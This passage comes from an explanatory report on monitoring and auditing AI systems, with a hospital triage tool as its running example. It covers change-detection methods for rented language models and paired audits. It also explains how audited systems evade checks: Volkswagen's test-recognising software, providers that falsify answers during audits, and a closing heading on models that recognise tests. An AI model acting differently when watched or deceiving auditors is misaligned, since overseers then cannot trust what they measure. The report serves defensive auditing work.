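D3M's guarantees assume that the right answer for given inputs has not changed, so it does not help with the new strain. It can also fail if the main model was poor from the start, because the alternatives may already disagree so much on old cases that a harmful change adds no further disagreement. The alternatives also all learned from the same records, so they may make similar errors and agree on a wrong answer. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that estimates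 become less reliable under a shift when all their evidence comes from the model being tested, so it adds a separate, broadly trained model as a second source.

D3M also requires the model to have a particular kind of last layer, so a hospital that buys a finished tool would need the supplier to build that layer in.

### How far off the estimates are

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on data whose true outcomes they knew. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for models whose confidence they had first calibrated on old data. The last two rows use pictures of living things, the first with the same subgroups as in training and the second with subgroups absent from training.

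| Test data | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence | Reweighting | Two-model disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 17.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 4.2 | 11.1 | 9.9 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 11.4 | 27.0 | 23.5 |

Thresholded confidence did best in all four rows, but its error nearly tripled when the subgroups were new. Its estimates will tend to be worse when cases look unfamiliar, which is when an operator most needs them.

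Later comparisons do not agree on a single best method. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) introduced PAPE, a method for binary predictions from tabular data. In a presentation of that work, Kivimäki (2025) reports that PAPE gave the best estimates of three performance measures across more than 900 dataset-model combinations, all based on US census data. Kivimäki adds that PAPE may fail if the relation between inputs and outcomes changes or if new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones. In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025), simply averaging the model's confidence scores beat more complex methods in many simulated cases of covariate shift, although the ranking depended heavily on the case.

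Real systems may face a change in the population and a data fault at once. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, tested this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. They compared reweighting with optimal transport, which matches each current case to an old one and uses the old case's outcome. Optimal transport assumes that the records have changed but the customers have not. The table shows the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct.

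| What changed | Assuming no change in performance | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault set half the activity records to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for the change it assumes and badly for the other. When both changes happened together, both methods did worse than assuming that performance had stayed the same. Reweighting fails on the data fault because it treats active customers as inactive when their records show zero, and inactive customers are more likely to leave.

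Leest and colleagues handle the two changes separately. They first reproduce the fault on old cases with known outcomes, for example by deleting ages at the rate they are now missing. They then reweight those cases using only data that the fault did not affect, run the model on them and compare its output with the known outcomes. In tests with missing data on twelve datasets, the average error in the estimated F1 score was 0.026, compared with 0.040 for reweighting alone and 0.048 for assuming no change.

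These tests favoured the method, because the researchers had introduced the faults themselves and knew what to reproduce. The errors grew when they left some faults out. In a 12-week trial on the streaming data, the method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled from the week before. The true outcomes took 37 days to arrive, so an operator relying on the estimate would have learned of the fall more than a month late.

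### When to act on an estimate

An estimate is more trustworthy if the hospital knows what changed and the method's assumption fits that cause. For example, reweighting by age is reasonable if the district's population has aged and doctors see the same illnesses as before. If nobody can explain the change, the hospital has little reason to trust the estimate, even if it looks precise.

The hospital can also test the method on past months whose outcomes are now known. If the estimates were typically off by three percentage points, an estimated drop of two points is not evidence of a fault. The test covers only the kinds of change that have already happened, so good results do not show that the estimates would be accurate for a new strain.

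Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, describe a test that turns an accuracy estimate into a decision. The operator sets the largest acceptable drop in accuracy, and the test initially assumes that the real drop is larger. It declares the model suitable only if the evidence against that assumption is strong, and otherwise returns "inconclusive". The researchers ran 29,000 experiments on three datasets. On one of these, a set of satellite images, the test detected every drop of more than 3%. But its false alarm guarantee depends on confidence estimates that are calibrated for the new cases, which nobody can ensure without assumptions. The researchers therefore recommend continued quality checks and adjusting the acceptable drop to allow for errors in the estimates.

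A low estimate is a good reason for the hospital to review real patients sooner, starting with the groups where the estimated drop is largest. Prediction-powered inference can then combine those reviews with the tool's scores. A reassuring estimate does not justify cancelling the regular random sample. For example, the failing district's estimated sensitivity is 74%, close enough to the normal 80% for staff to ignore, but a review of ten urgent patients from the district would reveal the fault 83% of the time.

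## Detecting unannounced changes in a supplied model or its software

Many organisations rent a model instead of running their own. Their software sends text to the supplier's servers through an interface called an API and receives the model's answer. Suppose the hospital's triage tool sends each patient's notes to a rented language model and turns the answer into a flag. If the supplier changes the model or its software, the tool may start missing urgent patients from the district, even though the incoming data has not drifted and the hospital has changed nothing.

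The supplier can change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, or store them at lower numerical precision to save money. It can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request. It can also send requests to different servers or change the software that runs on them. The model name the customer uses can stay the same through all of these changes.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that suppliers typically sell access to a fixed version of a model, but customers have no practical way to verify that it stays fixed. Suppliers have ordinary reasons to make changes, such as speeding up their servers or blocking a new way around the model's safety rules, and they may consider a change too minor to mention. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) discusses cases in which behaviour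 changes even though the supplier thinks it is still serving the same model.

Even when a supplier posts a notice, customers may learn little from it. In the first update of *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), OpenAI listed three affected services and wrote that it was investigating a potential issue, but did not describe how the model's answers had become worse.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

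Sometimes the supplier doesn't know about the change either. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made Claude models worse in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for very long inputs | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | A misconfiguration made unsuitable words likely, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer | 2 September |
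| Lost words | 25 or 26 August | A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable next word from the options | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first fault initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of those requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had repeated problems while others had none.

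The third fault had been hidden since December 2024 by a workaround that engineers added for a related problem. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause of that problem. The exposed fault came and went depending on unrelated operations, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks, and tried changes on small groups first. These did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still gets the test question right. The company also writes that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

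Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic could not tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August as the complaints grew more frequent and persistent. When complaints spiked on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, the reports pointed to no single cause.

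Afterwards Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate calculation behind the third fault with an exact one. It also promised better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening users' privacy.

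### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, describes a second case, in which the product built around the model had changed but the model behind the API had not.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen. The company's tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks, which it considered a good tradeoff. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

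On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude continued working without a record of why it had made earlier choices. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

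In the third change, on 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, staff ran a broader set of evaluations while removing individual lines from the instructions, and found that the new instruction caused a 3% drop on one evaluation. The company removed the instruction on 20 April.

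Users had been posting comparisons and benchmarks for weeks. The most prominent analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, used logs of past sessions. According to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), it found that between late February and early March Claude had begun reading fewer files before editing code and needed more correction. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, argued on Hacker News, under the name bcherny, that Anthropic had also stopped displaying the model's reasoning, so the logs could make Claude appear to reason less than it did. The users were right that the tool had become worse, but they could not tell from their logs which changes were responsible.

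Anthropic had announced the lower effort setting in a dialog inside the program, but one programmer in that discussion did not notice the change until the output deteriorated, and lost perhaps a day of work. A person who claimed to have written the log analysis added that Claude Code deletes its logs after 20 days by default. Users who had kept that default had no reference period to compare with.

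Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, writes that Anthropic's first responses implied that nothing was wrong. Anthropic later said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples had allowed it to find and fix the problems. It promised that more of its staff would use the same version as the public, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the instructions. It also promised a longer trial period and gradual release for changes that might make the model less capable.

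Programmers may be unusually good at noticing such faults because they can run the code and see it fail. A nurse who receives no flag for a patient has much less evidence of a fault.

### Changed instructions in Grok

The instructions can also change without the supplier's approval. On 14 May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change when Grok briefly censored some sources in February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide'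 due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from editing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. But on 7 July an update reactivated outdated instructions, and Grok began posting antisemitic replies. According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was live for 16 hours. xAI said that staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and tested the instructions to find which lines were responsible. These included directions to match the tone of a user's post and not to fear offending people. While the problem was still unfolding, xAI credited X's users with helping to identify it quickly, in a statement carried by Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

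Customers could not have relied on the published prompts to detect this. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, found that the line about not being afraid to offend never appeared in the prompts' published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand.

People noticed both changes because Grok's replies were public and either off topic or shocking. A triage tool instructed to treat reports of pain with slightly more suspicion could miss patients while all its replies looked normal.

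### Log-probability tracking

A customer can test the model directly instead of waiting for complaints. One way is to ask the same question repeatedly and compare the answers over time, but this usually takes many long answers because a language model's word choice is partly random. Chauvin and colleagues use log probabilities, which some APIs return with each answer and which are more informative than the text alone. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The APIs report the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities.

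These numbers also fluctuate when the model has not changed, because the calculation depends slightly on which other requests the server is processing and on which machine handles them. The method therefore needs a statistical test:

1. Send the same short prompt, such as the letter "x", several times during the reference period. Request one token each time and record the log probabilities.
2. Do the same later. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest value in that list for it.
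3. Calculate each token's average log probability in both batches, and take the mean absolute difference across all m tokens:

S = (1/m) × Σ |a_i − b_i|,

where a_i is token i's average in the first batch and b_i its average in the second.

4. Pool the replies from both batches, split them at random into two groups of the original size and calculate S again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits in which S is at least as large as the observed value.

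The last step is a permutation test. If the model has not changed, it makes no difference which batch a reply came from, so random splits of the pooled replies should often produce an S as large as the one from the original batches.

Suppose the hospital collects ten replies before and ten after a suspected change, and three tokens appear.

| Token | Average before | Average after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
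| A | −0.50 | −0.52 | 0.02 |
| B | −1.60 | −1.45 | 0.15 |
| C | −2.90 | −3.03 | 0.13 |

S is 0.30/3, or 0.10. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give 0.10 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and the hospital can conclude that something has changed.

To measure accuracy, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. They trained some a little further, removed weights from others and added random noise to the rest. They compared their method with a quiz of 100 algebra questions and with Model Equality Testing, which compares samples of longer answers to 25 prompts. In the table, the area under the curve measures how well each method separates changed models from unchanged ones.

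| Method | Area under the curve | 95% confidence interval | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap considerably, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking over the quiz is its lower cost. The costs are calculated at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for a customer who sends each prompt once an hour, so gathering ten new replies takes ten hours. Log-probability tracking was also better at detecting very small changes. It could reliably detect the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, compared with about 6% for the quiz and 50% for Model Equality Testing.

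Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular supplier, every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's replies with the previous day's and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three of the changes affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to be especially stable.

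The researchers asked four of the suppliers about earlier cases, and none confirmed a change. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly. The strict threshold makes false alarms unlikely but will miss small changes. Comparing adjacent days can also miss a gradual change, for the same reason that a drift chart with a moving reference period can.

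Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many suppliers' models, returned log probabilities. Suppliers can also restrict them. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter, which makes each test more expensive.

### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only the model's ordinary output. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are nearly tied as the model's first choice for the next token.

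The model's temperature setting, T, controls how randomly it chooses. If two tokens are far ahead of the rest and their internal scores differ by d, the model picks the leading one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

At a very low temperature, a tiny change in d can have a large effect if the tokens are tied, but almost none if one is clearly ahead. The table shows how often the model picks the leading token before and after d increases by 0.02.

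| Starting position | At T = 1 | At T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Tied (d = 0) | 50% → 50.5% | 50% → 88% |
| Clear leader (d = 1) | 73.1% → 73.5% | 100% → 100% |

To find border inputs, the customer sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce different answers. The customer then sends each of the kept prompts 50 times to learn how often each answer normally appears. In theory, answers should almost never tie exactly, but rounding and fluctuations in the servers' calculations make near-ties behave like ties.

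For each later test, the researchers send five border inputs three times each. Suppose an input used to produce "A" and "B" equally often and now produces "A" all three times. An unchanged model would give three identical answers 25% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence of a change. The chance that an unchanged model would do so for all five inputs is only about 0.1%.

On altered versions of nine open models, this method had an area under the curve of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly tests. The best alternative that also used only ordinary output reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year.

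The researchers also searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 suppliers. With up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one on 76% of the endpoints, or 78% if they included models that require extra reasoning text before they answer. A customer has to repeat the search for each model, because border inputs for one model are generally not border inputs for another.

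In a separate trial, they tested 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One was explained in the changelog of the supplier, Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model on 29 January. A customer who did not read the changelog could have kept using the old name without knowing that another model was answering. The causes of the other seven changes are unconfirmed, although changelog entries suggest a similar replacement for two.

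### Comparing the supplier with a trusted copy

Log-probability tracking and border inputs compare a model's outputs with its own earlier outputs. If the weights are public, the customer can instead run a trusted copy and compare the supplier's answers with the copy's. This can reveal a substitution that happened before the customer's first request.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send 100 ordinary prompts to the supplier once each and to their own copy of the model 100 times each. They score every answer by the typical position of its words in the copy's list of likely next tokens. They then rank the supplier's answer among the copy's 100 answers to the same prompt. If the models are the same, the supplier's answer is equally likely to take any rank, so the 100 ranks should be evenly spread. They check for an even spread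 with a statistical test that has a 5% false alarm rate.

The researchers tried this on compressed models, whose weights use 4 or 8 bits each instead of the usual 16. They varied the share of requests sent to the compressed version from none to all. The table shows the test's average power across those shares.

| Model | 4-bit version | 8-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.642 | 0.132 |
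| Mistral 7B | 0.586 | 0.049 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.392 | 0.049 |

For the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma, the rank-based test raised an alarm about as often as it would have if nothing had changed. Two rival methods had a power of no more than 0.09. The rank-based test was far better at detecting hidden instructions designed to disable a model's safety rules than at detecting these 8-bit versions, with an average power of at least 0.858 for the hidden instructions.

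The choice of prompt can make compression easier to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested a 4-bit version of a small Qwen model. With a prompt that allows many different answers, 42% of replies from the compressed model showed a detectable difference. With a prompt whose answers are more predictable, the figure was 6%, close to the false alarm rate of about 5%.

If a test on 100 everyday prompts fails to detect light compression, the compression may hardly matter for everyday use, but the result does not show that the district's patients are safe, because none of the prompts resembles their notes. The hospital should therefore also run planted records of urgent patients from the district through the whole tool. If it uses the same 40 records every night and a change at the supplier causes the fault in the district, the number flagged will fall from about 32 to about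 16. Staff can see this the next morning, whereas the drift chart needs 11 days. Including records with scores just above or below the threshold would make the set more sensitive, for the same reason that border inputs are more sensitive.

Planted records have to follow the same path as real ones, including the supplier's product, settings and instructions. The Claude Code changes did not affect the API, so a test sent straight to the API would have missed them. Even inside the product, a single prompt in a new session could not have triggered one of the bugs, because it appeared only after an hour of inactivity.

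### Harmless changes, faulty baselines and rare faults

A very sensitive test also detects changes that do no harm. When Zhu and colleagues examined Mistral 7B at one supplier, a rival test that compares answers character by character gave an alarm every time. The supplier was leaving out a space at the start of each answer, and the alarm rate fell to 21% after the researchers restored it. Log-probability tracking cannot show whether a change came from new hardware or a new model, or whether it affects anyone. After an alarm, the hospital still has to check a sample of recent cases by hand. Replaying stored cases can help find the cause.

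A test that compares the model with its past also depends on when the customer started monitoring. Someone who started monitoring Claude Code on 10 March 2026 would have recorded the lower effort setting as normal, and the first alarm might have come on 7 April, when Anthropic restored the better setting. Comparing the model with a trusted copy avoids this problem, but only for models with public weights. For other models, someone must check a sample of outputs from the reference period by hand, as for a drift chart.

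Faults that affect few requests are the hardest to detect. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, as at the start of the 2025 incident, the hospital would have to send about 370 test requests to have a 95% chance of reaching one of those servers. In a batch of 24, the chance is only 18%, and averaging one affected reply with 23 normal ones would dilute the difference. At the incident's peak, when 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, 18 test requests would give the same 95% chance. The hospital should also spread its tests over many sessions, since follow-up messages in one session may all go to the same server.

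Suppose the faulty servers catch only half of urgent patients instead of 80%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the tool's overall sensitivity falls from 80% to 79.8%, which means about one extra missed patient every four days. With 16% affected, it falls to 75.2%, which means nearly five extra missed patients a day.

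## Auditing a system by searching for its errors

In an audit, someone searches for faults by choosing inputs that might expose them. An audit can therefore find errors that have been there since the first day, which drift charts and nightly test records miss because they only detect changes. But because auditors deliberately pick suspicious cases, the error rate in an audit is a poor estimate of the error rate in ordinary use.

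### Paired tests

In a paired test, the auditor runs the same case twice and changes one detail that should not matter. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan measured discrimination by employers this way, using matched job applications with names such as Emily on some and Lakisha on others.

In the hospital example, the auditor could do the following:

1. Take the records of 200 consecutive patients from the district, or four days' worth.
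2. Copy each record and change only the district code.
3. Run both versions through the tool and count how many flags change in each direction.

Nobody has to find out which patients were urgent. About 20 of the 200 will be urgent. If the fault depends on the district code, the tool will flag about 8 of those 20 under the real code and 16 under the new one. If random variation in the tool's answers also causes one more patient to gain a flag and one to lose it, nine patients gain a flag in total and one loses it.

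The sign test shows whether such a split could be chance. If the code made no difference, each changed pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With n changed pairs, of which k went in the less common direction,

p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)] / 2^n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i pairs out of n. Here n is 10 and k is 1, so p is 2 × (1 + 10)/1,024, or about 0.02. A lopsided split like this would arise by chance only about one time in 50. Even if every change goes the same way, the auditor needs at least six changed pairs to get below 0.05.

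The test ignores unchanged pairs, so it does not measure the size of the effect. The auditor should also report that the new code added a net 8 flags per 200 patients.

Someone also has to judge whether the detail should matter. During an outbreak in the district, a patient's address would be a good reason for concern. The record may also contain other clues to the district, such as the name of the family doctor, and a tool that relies on those may give the same answer after the code changes. If the tool misses care-home residents because they have no fever, changing the code will not reveal this error.

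### A paired test of medical AI teams

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) ran paired tests on teams of language models that decide how urgently a patient needs care. They turned 120 real emergency cases into short descriptions and changed only the stated race, so that "a 47-year-old male" became "a 47-year-old Black male" or "a 47-year-old White male".

Each team had five copies of one model. The copies first rated the patient independently on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5, then revised their ratings over two rounds after reading some of the others' answers. A final call to the model combined the five answers into one decision. The researchers tried five models and four arrangements of who could read whose answers, and ran each of the 20 combinations three times.

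The teams rated the Black versions more urgent on average in 57 of the 60 runs, and there was no difference in the other three. The average gap for each combination was between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level. If every change were by one level, a gap of 0.05 would mean that a net five in every 100 patients were rated one level more urgent when described as Black. These higher ratings move other patients back in the queue for a reason unrelated to their illness.

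A sign test on these counts can overstate the evidence because the same patients appear repeatedly. In one arrangement, the team built on the Llama model gave different ratings in 14 of 360 pairs, and all 14 were more urgent for the Black version. If those 14 pairs were independent, p would be about 0.0001. But the 360 pairs are the same 120 patients run three times, so the 14 changes could come from as few as five patients, and five changes in one direction give a p of 0.06. The 60 runs also share those 120 patients, so although the direction is very consistent across models, the study gives less certainty about other patients than "57 of 60" suggests. An auditor who repeats each case should count it once, by the direction in which most of its runs changed.

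Other checks would have missed the gap. For the 60 cases with a recorded triage level, the teams' average error against that level differed by at most 0.044 of a level between the two versions. Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the gap either. When the researchers had two of the models explain their ratings, 62 of 720 pairs ended in different ratings, and none of the 1,983 explanations for those ratings mentioned race.

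Telling the last step to ignore race, or removing race from its input, did not fix the gap either. The gap changed by at most about 0.02, because the earlier ratings already reflected race. Warning every copy of the model about bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations. Wang and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to run the whole system on each version of a patient and compare the final decisions, since testing one model alone cannot show what a team will do.

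### Searching for the worst-served group

A paired test requires the auditor to suspect that a particular detail matters. Without such a suspicion, the auditor can take cases with known outcomes, divide them into many groups and look for the group in which the tool does worst. A computer can do this by trying every combination of recorded features, or by training a small decision tree to predict which cases the tool gets wrong.

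The search is difficult because there are so many possible groups. If a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each of ten yes-or-no features, there are 3^10, or 59,049, possible definitions. Choosing each query based on earlier answers can save effort, but *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that the number of queries must still grow with the complexity of the comparisons an auditor wants to make.

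With so many groups, some will look bad by chance, as in the earlier check of 20 districts. Suppose the auditor splits each district into patients under and over 60, which makes 40 groups, and again has 10 urgent cases from each. At the same 3.3% false alarm rate per group, the chance that a sound tool catches 5 or fewer of the 10 cases in at least one group is 1 − 0.967^40, or 74%. An auditor who reports the worst group will therefore usually report a sensitivity of 50% or less for a sound tool.

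The remedy is to write down the definition of the worst group and then test it on cases not used in the search. Suppose two groups look bad. The auditor collects 20 new urgent cases from each and decides in advance to confirm a fault in a group if the tool caught 12 or fewer of its 20 cases. That rule has a false alarm rate of 3.2% for each group, and a 98% chance of confirming a fault if the true sensitivity is 40%.

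| Group | Caught in the search | Caught in the new cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-60s in another district | 5 of 10 | 16 of 20 | Not confirmed |
| Over-60s in the failing district | 4 of 10 | 9 of 20 | Confirmed |

The first group was probably unlucky. Combining its two samples would give 21 of 30, or 70%, which still looks low, but only because the total includes the unlucky results that put the group on the list. The auditor should therefore use only the new cases. Changing the definition to "over 65" after seeing the new cases would start a new search and require another fresh sample.

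New cases take time to collect. If the over-60s in the failing district include three urgent patients a day, finding 20 takes about a week. In a group with one urgent patient a week, it would take almost five months. An auditor who already has enough checked cases can instead set half aside before the search and use them only for confirmation.

Wang and colleagues report one result that still needs this step. They also compared male and female versions of patients. In one arrangement, the models' requests for scans shifted during the discussion in ten cases, each time towards the men. The teams' final decisions showed no gap between the sexes. Ten out of ten gives a p of 0.002, but a pattern could have appeared in any of six kinds of decision and at several stages. The researchers call the finding exploratory.

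### What each level of access allows

Most auditors see only a system's outputs. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021) reviews 62 algorithm audits, of which 30 collected outputs by scraping websites and only a few examined code. Paired tests and group searches work with outputs alone if the auditor can submit cases or has enough past ones. These methods show that a tool fails for certain patients, but usually not why, and the tool may perform differently for patients unlike those tested.

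Training data can reveal the cause of a distortion. For example, it could show that developers trained the triage tool to predict admissions to intensive care instead of need, much as other developers trained the health-risk score to predict costs. The data can also show that a group is missing or has unreliable labels. But two models trained on the same data can make different errors, so the auditor still has to test the model.

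With a copy of the model, an auditor can run any number of tests without the supplier seeing them or altering the answers. The auditor can measure how the score responds to small changes in each input, and can look for planted objectives. However, the copy may differ from what the hospital uses, and testing it would not reveal a faulty code list in the hospital's own software.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
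|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Error rates and unequal treatment on the cases tested | The cause, and behaviour on untested cases |
| Training data | What the model learned to predict, and from whom | What errors the model actually makes |
| The model itself | Behaviour on any input, without the supplier's involvement | Whether the hospital runs the same model, and faults in the software around it |

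### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

An audit can also fail because the system behaves differently during testing. The best-known case involved diesel cars. US regulators measured their exhaust gases in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers and followed a published sequence of speeds.

In 2013, engineers from West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment into three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned the work. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, met the US limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

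Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014. California's regulator tested updated cars the following year and found that their emissions were still too high. When regulators would not approve the company's 2016 diesel models, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that its cars contained software that recognised the laboratory test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emission controls fully only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

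The road measurements exposed this because they compared the same cars inside and outside the test. Repeating the laboratory test on any number of cars would not have exposed it.

### Audits that a company can anticipate

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report about scam advertisements on Meta's platforms in Japan. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators were using, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found, so the regulators saw fewer scams than they otherwise would have. A company can do something similar with an AI system if it knows what the auditor will ask.

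Researchers have studied two versions of this problem. In the first, the company answers honestly during the audit and changes its model afterwards. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) assumes that the new model must still give the same answers to the auditor's old questions, since the auditor could ask them again. Suppose an auditor checks how a lender treats 200 randomly chosen people from a group of 400. If the lender's model is flexible enough, the lender can later change its decisions about the other 200, moving the group's approval rate by up to 50 percentage points. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its result stays accurate after any change the assumption allows. They describe a method that achieves this with the fewest questions, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

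Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that clever questions do not help if the model can fit any set of answers. The difference between two groups' approval rates can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. After an audit, the range of differences still open to the company is

2 − (share of group A checked + share of group B checked).

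Checking 10% of each group leaves a range of 1.8, whichever people the auditor picks, so random sampling does as well as any other method. That range is a worst case, because a company that changed all the unchecked answers might make its model useless. But in experiments with four common types of model, the more flexible ones generally left more room for manipulation. The researchers therefore argue that regulators need more than a model's outputs.

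In the second version, the company gives false answers during the audit itself. If an auditor checks 400 people, 200 from each group, one altered answer moves a group's rate by half a percentage point. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues calculate that hiding an excess gap of one point takes only two altered answers.

Auditors can defend themselves with check cases whose correct answers they already know, but only if these stay secret. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, prove that a company that knows the auditor's reference data can always find answers that look both fair and honest. They add that auditors currently have to notify companies in advance. If a company alters m of n answers, and the auditor has k check cases that each have a probability q of going unrecognised, the chance of catching at least one alteration is

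1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k.

With 2 of 400 answers altered, 50 check cases and q at 80%, that is 18%.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose to raise m by hiding which answers the auditor reads. The company first answers a larger set of cases and commits to the answers. The auditor then reads some of them through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up entries in a database without its owner learning which ones. Because the company does not know which answers the auditor will read, it has to falsify more of them. The table shows calculations for a company that wants to hide half of its gap from an auditor with 50 check cases.

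| Data | Answers to alter, ordinary audit | Answers to alter, hidden questions | Chance of detection, ordinary | Chance of detection, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending risk, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the questions helps in every row, though very little in the last. The gap in that row was under one percentage point and the smaller group made up only 8% of the cases, so a few false answers were enough. A hospital auditing a small district would have the same difficulty, and should include far more patients from that district than its share of admissions would give.

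### When the model recognises a test

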